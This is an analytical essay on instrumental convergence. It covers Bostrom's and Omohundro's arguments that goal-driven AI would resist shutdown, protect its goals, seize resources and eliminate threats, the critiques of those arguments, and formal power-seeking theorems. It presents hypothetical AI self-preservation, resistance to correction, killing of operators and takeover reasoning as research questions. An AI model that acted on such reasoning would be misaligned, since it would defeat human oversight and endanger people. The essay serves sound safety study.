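# Whether an advanced AI would have a concept of threat, and when it would have a reason to eliminate rivals or obstacles

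## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might do serious harm and how to prevent it, ask whether an advanced AI would treat people or other machines as threats, and whether it would then have a reason to get rid of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a much-quoted answer in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He considered a machine far more intelligent than any human, whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. He argued that in many situations this machine would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and "to eliminate potential threats". Humans might be among those threats, he added, and they certainly count as resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow quotes the passage, tests it with decision theory, and accepts only part of it.

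Bostrom's sentence combines three separate claims. The claim about motives is that a goal like computing pi gives an agent reasons to keep running and to gather resources. The claim about thought is that the agent would represent the things that could stop it as threats, rather than merely behave in ways that happen to keep it safe. The claim about choice is that eliminating something that could stop the agent serves the goal better than leaving it alone, avoiding it or bargaining with it.

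An example shows how a threat, a rival and an obstacle differ. A program runs in a data centre, and its only goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. An operator who can switch it off is a possible threat. A weather-forecasting program that needs the same computers is a rival. The disk that holds the digits is an obstacle once it is full.

The pi program could have the drives without having a concept of threat. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two routes by which a system might come to gather computing power. In the first, the system understands that it is a program and that it achieves more on bigger machines. In the second, programmers add computing power, the system's results improve, and training reinforces whatever behaviour went with the improvement. Self-protective behaviour could also arise by the second route. If versions of the pi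 program that wrote backup copies at night scored better in training, the surviving version would write backup copies too. An onlooker might conclude that it was guarding against the operator, but the program need not have any internal representation of the operator or of danger.

Recognising a threat also doesn't settle what to do about it. The pi program might model the operator well enough to know the hour at which she tends to shut machines down, and still do best by leaving her in place, because she also replaces failed disks and pays for the electricity. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of an agent that gathers and spends resources across the regions of a universe. In their model, the agent trades and cooperates only while that brings it more than taking the resources by force or other means. Bostrom (2012), in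 *The Superintelligent Will*, attached a similar condition to his own example of a pi-calculating agent, which turns on humanity when it expects more decimals from destroying the species than from continued cooperation. Whether eliminating a threat serves an agent better than cooperating therefore depends on its situation as much as on its goal.

An AI can also eliminate something when no threat is involved. In a widely repeated remark, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". A pi program of that kind would remove its operator much as it would delete old files from the disk. So even good evidence that a machine has no concept of threat would give little reassurance about what it might destroy.

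The line of thought is older than Bostrom's example. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. An AI Alignment Forum entry, *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, says only that he "possibly" originated the story. Yudkowsky (2001) retold it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* and described "convergent subgoals" that many different goals share, though he thought they were no grave problem for an AI whose makers had got its goals right. The remark about atoms comes from his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which he circulated as a draft (Yudkowsky 2006) and then published in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008).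 In the same year, Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Bostrom recast this in 2012 as the thesis of instrumental convergence. That paper's conclusion already includes the phrase about eliminating potential threats, and a footnote to it mentions human beings. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Instrumental Convergence*, puts much more weight on rivals. The supplement argues that an artificial superintelligence would prefer that humans not build another one, since it might then have to divide the universe's resources or might not survive.

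### Agents, goals and expected utility

An agent is a system that chooses its actions according to their expected effect on some goal. A pocket calculator that shows pi to ten places when someone presses a key is not an agent, because it doesn't choose among actions. The pi program is an agent if, for example, it compares staying on its present machine with moving to a faster one and picks whichever it predicts will yield more digits. It is unclear whether powerful AI has to be an agent. Gallow raises the worry that a machine could play chess, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting anything, and calls it fair, but sets it aside to examine what would follow if the machine did have desires.

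A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with a final one. The pi program's final goal is to compute digits, and getting electricity is an instrumental goal. *If Anyone Builds It* compares instrumental goals to refuelling, which almost all drivers need to do at some point, wherever they are going. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals share many instrumental ones. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unaltered, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He mentions getting rid of threats only in his conclusion, presumably as a consequence of these five, and doesn't argue for it separately.

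Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests a felt urge that willpower sometimes resists. He observes that people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want, and nobody would normally call this a drive.

The choice of pi favours the argument because the digits never run out. In 2001, Yudkowsky pointed out that an agent with a "once-off" goal, one that no later event can undo, has no use for surviving after it succeeds. A program whose goal is to have printed the first thousand digits might be such an agent. Bostrom doubted that a small target is enough to stop an agent from accumulating resources. A machine that had made exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check and recheck the count, as long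 as no other action had a higher expected utility.

Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome to the agent, weighted by its probability and summed. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o₁*, *o₂* and so on,

EU(*a*) = P(*o₁* | *a*) × U(*o₁*) + P(*o₂* | *a*) × U(*o₂*) + …

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is its value. Suppose that the pi program can compute 1,000 billion digits in a night, that each billion is worth one unit, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator switches it off at the start and the whole night is lost. Carrying on as usual has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. Suppose next that the program could first copy itself to another machine, which takes 5 per cent of the night and makes the switch harmless. Copying is then worth 950, and the program has an instrumental reason to do it. But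 if the operator watches for unauthorised copies, and copying raises the chance that she shuts everything down to 20 per cent, its value falls to 0.8 × 950 = 760 and the program does better to carry on. The goal is the same in both cases. Gallow presses this distinction against Bostrom in general terms: a thing can be valuable to have and still not be worth pursuing, in the way that most people could use a billion dollars and sensibly never try to make it.

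### Any goal, at any level of intelligence

In the formula, U can be any assignment of numbers to outcomes. Orthogonality is the claim that intelligence doesn't determine U either. Bostrom holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however clever or dull it is. He admits a few marginal exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated motives, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

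Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A machine could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts, even if such facts exist and would move anyone who fully grasped them. This is his answer to the objection that a sufficiently wise mind would see what is worth pursuing and would hardly settle on calculating pi. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way but is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire would also support orthogonality, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if beliefs alone can motivate, an agent's standing desires might be strong enough to override them.

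Some writers reject the separation of goals from intelligence. Mark Waser, quoted by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, held in 2008 that ethics is "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", so that capable systems would tend towards it. Other sceptics about AI catastrophe accept the separation but dispute later steps in the argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 12*, writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and accuses the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. His objection applies to stories in which robots crave dominance, but not to the pi program, whose reasons for gathering computers have nothing to do with status. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), replying to Yudkowsky point by point, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the thesis too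 full of jargon to judge.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom says it does not follow that designers could easily give a machine whatever goal they chose. The thesis also leaves open which goals are likely. Gallow mentions the idea that a system trained for a particular task is more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to have one of the countless other desires it might have had. If the thesis holds, a superintelligent pi program is possible, but nobody has shown that it is probable.

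### Threats, rivals and obstacles

A threat to an agent is anyone or anything that might lower the agent's expected utility. The operator is a threat to the pi program if she might switch it off, and a flood in the data centre is a threat in the same sense, even though no one intends it. Whether something is a threat depends on the agent. The same operator is no threat to a program that has finished its only task.

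Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's example of a related mistake. Old pulp magazine covers showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though any creature would find her attractive. Yudkowsky supposes that the artists never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. People can make the same mistake about danger by assuming that what threatens them would threaten any other mind. A person faced with deletion would be alarmed, but Bostrom notes that software able to make exact copies of itself may have little reason to protect any one copy.

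A rival is another agent that wants the same resources or an incompatible outcome. The weather program is a rival to the pi program even if it never does anything to it or has any information about it, because processor-hours spent on forecasts yield no digits. An obstacle is anything, agent or not, that makes the goal harder to reach just by being where it is, such as the full disk. One thing can be several of these at once. The weather program is also a threat if it can seize processors that the pi program is using, and human beings appear in Bostrom's sentence both as possible threats and as material. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The pi program can get past a full disk by buying another, but a rival may be willing to share, and a threat may go away if the pi program gives it no reason to act.

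The word "threat" can mean either a danger or an ultimatum, and the two are easy to confuse. In an ultimatum, one agent tells another that it will do harm unless the other complies, as in "Give up half your processors or I will cut the power." Unlike a danger, an ultimatum needs a speaker, a demand and a listener who can respond. An operator who switches machines off without saying anything is a danger but has issued no ultimatum. A rival that demands half the processors but has no access to the power supply has issued an ultimatum without being much of a danger. *If Anyone Builds It* uses "threat" to mean a danger when it describes a machine with strange goals as a threat even if the machine has no active desire to harm anyone. From here on, "threat" means a danger, not an ultimatum.

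Elimination, too, covers more than killing. It means permanently ending something's ability to interfere, whether by destroying it, disabling it or taking its resources. If the pi program permanently cancelled the operator's password, and she had no other way to reach the switch, it would have eliminated her as a threat without harming her. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It describes several of the AI's likely aims in this broader sense: removing people's ability to bother it, and either permanently removing their ability to build competing AIs or reaching a position so strong that no competitor could inconvenience it. An argument that an agent has reason to do that much does not show that it has reason to kill anyone, although the supplement predicts a dire outcome for humans either way.

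### What it takes to have a concept of threat

A concept is an internal representation that groups different cases, extends to new ones and influences the choice of actions. It doesn't require a word or a feeling. The pi program might learn to save its digits whenever the operator logs in, and separately learn to move to another machine when the room gets hot. It could have both habits without representing what a log-in and a hot room have in common. It would have something closer to a concept of threat if a single internal state stood for "this may stop the count" and became active in both cases. That state would also have to become active in a case for which the program had no habit, such as the first time a court ordered the data centre to close, and lead the program to save its work.

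## How a goal is said to produce self-preservation and resource acquisition

Omohundro argued for the drives with the example of a chess-playing robot. At a 2008 conference, Ron Arkin ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied in his own talk that even a chess robot could do harm (Self-Aware Systems, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, 2009). In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he used the example to work through the drives one at a time. The robot's utility function, the rule that gives each outcome its value, rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players.

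### Self-protection

Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to keep anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. He was responding to roboticists, who often reassure nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. His argument is short because it leaves several premises unstated.

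A robot's goal gives it a reason to preserve itself only if there is still work to do after someone might switch it off, such as more games to win. This premise fails once a robot has achieved a one-time goal of the kind Yudkowsky described, such as fetching a quart of milk. The robot's own work must also make a difference to how well the goal is achieved. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one may serve that goal best by destroying itself and leaving everything to the more capable one.

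The robot must also model itself. An ordinary chess engine searches only positions on a board, so it never considers the possibility of being unplugged. Finally, the goal must not favour stopping. Gallow gives the extreme exception of an agent whose only desire is to end its own existence. Designers could also make an agent place some value on obeying its off switch, and an agent unsure of its own goal might take a person reaching for the switch as evidence that it was pursuing the wrong one.

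Omohundro then argues that if the robot believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it will form the subgoal of stopping him permanently. Since its utility function gives no negative weight to murder, he says, it "will become a killer". But a robot that gives murder no weight is merely indifferent to whether the roboticist lives. It has a reason to kill him only if killing him would win more chess games than anything else it could do, such as fitting a second battery.

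Omohundro lists many milder forms of protection. The robot could harden its body, store copies of its data in several places, guard against intruders and learn to detect deception. It could also copy itself, but he thinks each copy would usually still protect itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies'.

### Preservation of the goal

Omohundro argues that the chess robot would resist being changed to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. This conclusion holds only if the change would alter the robot's behavior for the worse and the robot judges the altered future by its current goal.

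Gallow constructs a case in which an agent best serves its goal by changing it. The agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want to press the right one instead, and pressing the right one brings the old desire back. To protect its goal, the agent would have to avoid pressing the button it wants to press. Omohundro's exceptions are less contrived. A system that has run out of money might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might agree to changes that keep some of its original goals rather than face destruction. In each of these cases the agent gives up part of its goal because refusing would set that goal back further.

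Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object to the principle itself, arguing that instrumental rationality permits an agent to drop its goals. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so they argue that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had. But in an online discussion of the paper, Southan agrees that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and says that the argument doesn't predict what any AI will do.

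The obvious reply is that Ronya acted irrationally on Monday. One critic in the discussion argues this way using another of the paper's examples, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be. Southan and his co-authors answer that depriving oneself of a means one will need is normally irrational, but not when that means is the goal itself, because by the time the wall stays unpainted, Marian no longer has the goal of painting it. The critic replies that neglecting the means is what makes her irrational, whether or not any failure follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines people as instrumentally rational insofar as they adopt suitable means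 to their ends. This fits the critic's view well, since pressing the button is a suitable means to an end Marian has when she decides.

Another participant put the difference into symbols. Let *s_t* be the state of the world at time *t*, let V₀ be the values the agent has at the start, and let V_t be whatever values it has at time *t*. An agent might choose its actions so as to maximise either of two sums:

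E[ Σ V₀(*s_t*) ]  or  E[ Σ V_t(*s_t*) ]

where E is the expected value and Σ adds up over time. Suppose that the chess robot, left alone, will win 100 games of chess. If it accepts the change, it will win 50 games of chess and 80 of checkers, and will value both equally. Judged by its present values, the change costs it 50 wins, so a robot that maximises the left-hand sum resists. A robot that maximises the right-hand sum accepts, since 130 is more than 100. It would do better still to give itself a goal so easy that it could hardly fail, which is why the participant doubted that anyone would get much use out of such a machine.

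Southan rejects both descriptions because he thinks a goal's failure stops mattering once the agent has given the goal up. He grants that developers may well build agents that judge the future by their present goals, but says that an argument from how developers build AI covers fewer minds than Omohundro and Bostrom meant to cover. His objection does not apply to the chess robot, which judges the whole future by a single utility function and so has a reason to protect that function. The objection does show that goal preservation follows from valuing the future this way, and that having a goal may not be enough to produce it.

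### Acquisition of resources

The chess robot needs computers to run on and could use money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro infers that it would break into computers and rob banks. This follows only if more resources bring more wins, the robot never has enough of them, and the resources help its chess more than the effort of getting them hurts it. The robot's goal must also contain nothing that counts against theft.

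The premise about costs fails in Gallow's milk example. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources or improving its own mind only delays the delivery. The LessWrong Wiki mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, so acquiring more would itself go against its goal.

Omohundro expects a system to prefer getting resources early, because it can use them for longer and can keep others from using them. If other agents already have the resources, he writes, the system will have reason to get them through "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". We can't tell from this list which method the system would choose, because that would depend on the disadvantages of each.

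A system can also use its existing resources better. Omohundro describes a drive towards efficiency, since a better search algorithm takes the robot effort to develop only once and helps in every later game, and a drive towards self-improvement, which would eventually lead it to redesign itself completely. He adds a "resource balance principle": the system should divide its resources so that a little more would add the same expected utility in any use. If an extra hour of computing brings three wins when the robot studies openings and one when it studies endgames, it should move hours to openings until an extra hour adds as many wins in either. The same reasoning limits acquisition. The robot should stop acquiring resources when another hour of chess practice would win more games than another hour spent planning a robbery.

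### From a chess robot to agents in general

The chess robot would resist the roboticist and seek money without being programmed to, because its utility function rewards only chess. Omohundro says such tendencies will appear "unless explicitly counteracted", which designers could do by adding terms to the function, such as a penalty for harming people. Such penalties would have to be large enough to outweigh the gains from harm. If being turned off would mean 1,000 fewer wins and the penalty for a murder equaled ten losses, the robot could still score higher by killing. Omohundro recommends giving machines cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement, as human societies do with dangerous people. Without such measures, he writes, the robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

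In 2008 Omohundro expected the drives in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". Bostrom turned this into a more cautious thesis about a population of agents. He listed five things that would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and concluded that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. The five overlap with Omohundro's drives. An agent that stays in existence with its goals unaltered will still be working on its task later, and better cognition, better technology and more resources will let it get more done. Because the thesis is about what is likely, a single counterexample such as a milk-fetching robot doesn't refute it. Critics have to show that goals like fetching milk are common, or that the reasoning fails even for goals like winning at chess.

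### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's statement moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates this into claims of rising strength:

- Goal Realization: some things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
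- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad thinks the case for AI catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, while its defenders often argue only for Goal Realization. He is sure money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue money to some degree, but few would do so at great expense to others. Very few want to rule the world, and most wouldn't want to even if they could.

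Gallow points out that a billion dollars may not be worth the effort and risk of getting it. Defenders of Bostrom answer that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources so easily that its costs would be much lower than ours. Gallow responds that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the costs will be low is assuming something about the agent's desires. He thinks that, given orthogonality, nobody is entitled to make such an assumption by reasoning alone.

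Both sides are partly right, as the chess robot can show. Suppose that the money from a bank would bring it 200 extra wins and that getting caught would cost it 1,000. If *p* is its chance of getting away, the robbery changes its expected number of wins by

200*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*).

With an 80 per cent chance of escape, the robot loses 40 wins on average and should not rob the bank. At 99 per cent, it gains 188. Greater ability can thus make robbery worthwhile without changing what the robot wants. But if the robot also counted a robbery as equal to 500 lost games, it would be worse off even if it were certain to escape. Greater ability reduces the risk of failure but not the weight an agent gives to what it destroys by succeeding. The defenders' reply works for an agent that cares only about chess, but it doesn't establish how many advanced AIs would be like that.

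### More resources than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions even the claim that resources are useful. On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. Bostrom writes of increasing the chances that a goal is achieved, and Sharadin asks what baseline the increase is measured against.

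The natural answers run into trouble. Suppose that the baseline is doing nothing, and that a job applicant will certainly get the job as long as he does nothing more. Doing nothing can't be more likely to succeed than doing nothing, so on this account it doesn't promote his goal, though it guarantees it. Suppose instead that the baseline is whatever he would do otherwise. He can secure the job by writing to the head of department, but if he didn't, he would write to the dean, which would work just as well. On this account, writing to the head of department doesn't promote his goal either. Sharadin concludes that promotion always involves a comparison between two actions. Doing *A* rather than *B* promotes a goal *G* if and only if

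P(*G* | *A*) > P(*G* | *B*).

Sharadin then argues that the danger depends on what the alternative to extreme resources is. For almost any goal, seeking extreme resources is better than seeking none, but this is dangerous only if the agent has no third option, such as seeking moderate resources. He compares it to a man called Brett who, whatever his goals, has more reason to cook and eat people than to cook and eat poison. We needn't fear Brett unless he is likely to face that choice. It would be far more worrying if nearly every agent had reason to seek extreme rather than moderate resources, but Sharadin thinks this is false. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

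He also argues that it doesn't help to say an action promotes a goal when it makes the world match the goal more closely. If a person who wants gum has a million dollars and gains one more, the world is no closer to one in which he has the gum.

Bostrom's example of a machine that keeps recounting its paperclips suggests a reply, that extra resources might always let an AI become a little more certain it has achieved its goal. This reply is harder to apply when someone wants gum right now, since a long check would come too late. But many tasks have no such deadline, and under Sharadin's comparison, even a very small gain in probability would count as promoting the goal.

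Goals without an upper limit, such as calculating the digits of pi, are harder for him to deal with. He concedes that a superintelligence with such a goal would be frightening if seeking extreme resources does promote it, but says nobody has shown that most possible goals are of this kind. He also doubts that seeking extreme resources generally promotes such goals, because it is more difficult than seeking moderate resources and can fail in worse ways. This last point is weaker for a more capable agent, which is more likely to succeed, just as the chess robot's robbery became worthwhile when its chance of escape rose.

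### Whether training would produce such goals

If so much depends on what an agent wants, defenders need a reason to expect that the machines people build will have dangerous goals. Many of them appeal to misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that people did not intend or would not want. Thorstad reconstructs this as an argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit with two premises. The first is that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and the second is that such agents would probably pursue some things far enough to disempower humanity.

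Thorstad replies that the premises use misalignment in different senses. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would fear it. To threaten humanity, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal enough to outweigh that harm. He accepts that training can go wrong in smaller ways. Designers may reward the wrong thing. For example, a system rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. An agent may also learn a goal that fits its training but not a new setting. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He denies that any known example comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires, and points out that many involve very simple systems.

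Thorstad also expects more capable systems to make fewer errors of this kind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours if it were a superintelligent computer with that sole aim. It refused and gave moral reasons. He argues that broad training on human writing gives a system enough understanding not to take such a goal literally, and reduces the number of ways its goals could go wrong in new situations.

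His evidence on this point is thin. The model answered a question in a conversation and had no cancer research to carry out, so its answer shows what it would write, not necessarily what it would do. A system can also understand a moral reason without giving it any weight, as Bostrom's distinction between intelligence and final goals allows. Thorstad observes that a system that wanted to disempower people "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans", so such a system would also have had a reason to refuse.

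## What has been proved about these drives

Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of goals, so the example of a chess robot, one agent with one goal, is not enough to test it. A test has to specify which goals are possible and work out how many of them would make a given action the best one. Several researchers have done this with mathematical models and proved that, under certain conditions, many kinds of goals favour keeping options open, avoiding shutdown or taking resources. None of their theorems is directly about eliminating a rival.

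### Power as average attainable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that moves among a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine how likely each next state is. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. The paper uses optimal policies, which collect as much reward as possible, to represent a highly intelligent agent.

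If the agent passes through the states *s₀*, *s₁*, *s₂* and so on, the value of its path is

R(*s₀*) + γR(*s₁*) + γ²R(*s₂*) + …

where R is the reward function and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of what it would count for now. With γ close to 1, the distant future matters almost as much as the present.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take each possible reward function as a goal, find the highest value the agent could attain from its present state under that goal, and average the results:

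Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V(*s*) − R(*s*) ]

Here V(*s*) is the highest attainable value starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The definition subtracts R(*s*) because the agent cannot influence the reward of the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the sum from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If an agent moves to a state with reward *r* and stays there forever, it collects γ*r* + γ²*r* + …, which equals γ*r* / (1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives *r*.

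Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down can never leave that state, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. The result depends on which goals go into the average. If being shut down were the only goal the agent could have, the shutdown state would give it the most power.

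### Counting relabellings

Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that most goals favour the room without first deciding which goals are likely. They take any reward function, shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour the room.

A small case shows how this works. An agent can either shut down or enter a room with two states, A and B, and stay in whichever it likes. It cares about its average reward over the long run, so the reward it collects on the way doesn't matter. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3:

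| Shutdown | State A | State B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |

The room is best in four cases and shutdown in two. If the room has *n* states, shutdown is best only when it has the highest of the *n* + 1 rewards, so the room is best in *n*/(*n* + 1) of the cases. That is 91 per cent for ten states and 99.9 per cent for a thousand.

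The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment makes shutdown best, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and state A puts the highest reward in the room, so the room becomes best. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours the room, so at least as many assignments favour the room as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues extend this to much larger environments. They compare two actions, where the set of possible futures that one opens up contains, after some states are swapped in pairs, a copy of every future that the other opens up. If the agent can't reach those states in any other way, the action with more futures is optimal for at least as many relabellings of any reward function. This is what they mean by "most", and it allows for ties. When every state has the same reward, for instance, relabelling changes nothing and both actions are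 equally good.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies a related theorem to the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules of movement but not its usual score. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game stays on one "game over" screen forever. Other directions lead to thousands of situations in which the player could remain. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward therefore doesn't go left, even though most of those functions don't resemble the usual score.

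These results apply only if the agent gives weight to rewards beyond the next state. When the discount factor γ is 0, it considers only the next state, and if the rewards are independent random draws from the same distribution, entering the room is no more likely to be best than shutting down.

The action that leads to more power is not always optimal for more goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which going north leads to a power of 3/4 and going north-east to a power of 2/3, yet north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Power is an average over goals, so large gains for a few goals can raise it. Suppose three goals are equally likely. If one action is worth 10, 1 and 1 under them and another is worth 2 under each, the first has double the average but is the better choice for only one goal. Gallow adds that having more options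 can itself be a disadvantage, because an agent has to spend time considering them and others may resent the agent for having them.

### What the count leaves out

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) disputes what people infer from the theorem. The theorem concerns an agent that keeps its options open and avoids being shut down, not one that disempowers humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower others.

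This gap matters for the question of elimination because, in the model, an agent avoids shutdown whether it walks away from the switch or kills the operator. The operator appears, if at all, as part of the rule that determines the next state. Finding out which method is better would require adding both to the model, with their risks and their effects on later states. Thorstad also points out that an agent that regarded shutdown as best could seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense by shutting itself down, which would take nothing away from anyone.

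He then uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the room has two states and Dreamland has a hundred, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 100 of every 102 cases. The argument that predicted an agent would avoid shutdown now predicts that it would choose to enter Dreamland.

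Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two unattractive replies. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are all much alike and would value them much as it values shutdown, then the number of states no longer determines what the agent does, which also weakens the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown. If they instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then designers have an easy remedy for the danger.

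The remedy may be harder to achieve than it looks. For Dreamland to have the higher count, it must contain a copy of whatever the agent could do outside, and a simulation running on a computer would presumably have far fewer states than the world around it. A real agent that valued its Dreamland might also care about the electricity supply, which the model leaves out by assuming the agent can never leave. Still, the example shows that the result depends on how one divides the world into states. A modeller who split shutdown into a thousand states, one for each resting position of the robot's arm, would get a different count even though the robot was the same.

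Thorstad's other main objection is that relabelling does not predict what a given agent will do. An agent with a fixed reward function acts on that function, and the rewards it might have had under another labelling are irrelevant. This holds even if the agent is uncertain about its rewards, because the expected reward it maximises already includes that uncertainty. The count is informative only if designers could easily have ended up with one of the shuffled versions. Thorstad's example is someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we shuffle the true moral values of these four acts, helping comes out best in only a quarter of the cases, but this does not show that a person of ordinary decency is likely to harm her.

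Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that some relabellings may be more likely in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem doesn't measure this difficulty. It does show that a machine needs no special survival instinct to avoid shutdown, which answers critics who say the worry comes from treating machines as people. How often real machines would avoid shutdown depends on which rewards people give them and what they learn from those rewards.

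### Taking resources from a region the agent does not value

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had earlier proved a result closer to Bostrom's point about human beings as material. Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent adds up its utility for the final state of each region, and spending resources in a region makes more actions available there. An agent is indifferent to a region if no change there affects its utility.

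The proofs turn on what they call a "cheap lunch". This is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually pay back the energy that went into making them. If an agent is indifferent to a region and has a cheap lunch there that fits with an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan does so. The conclusion even survives some concern for the region. Let *u* be the best the agent can do elsewhere without the region's resources, U the utility it can get elsewhere with them, and Δ the most that any change in the region could matter to it. Every optimal plan takes resources from the region if

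U > *u* + Δ.

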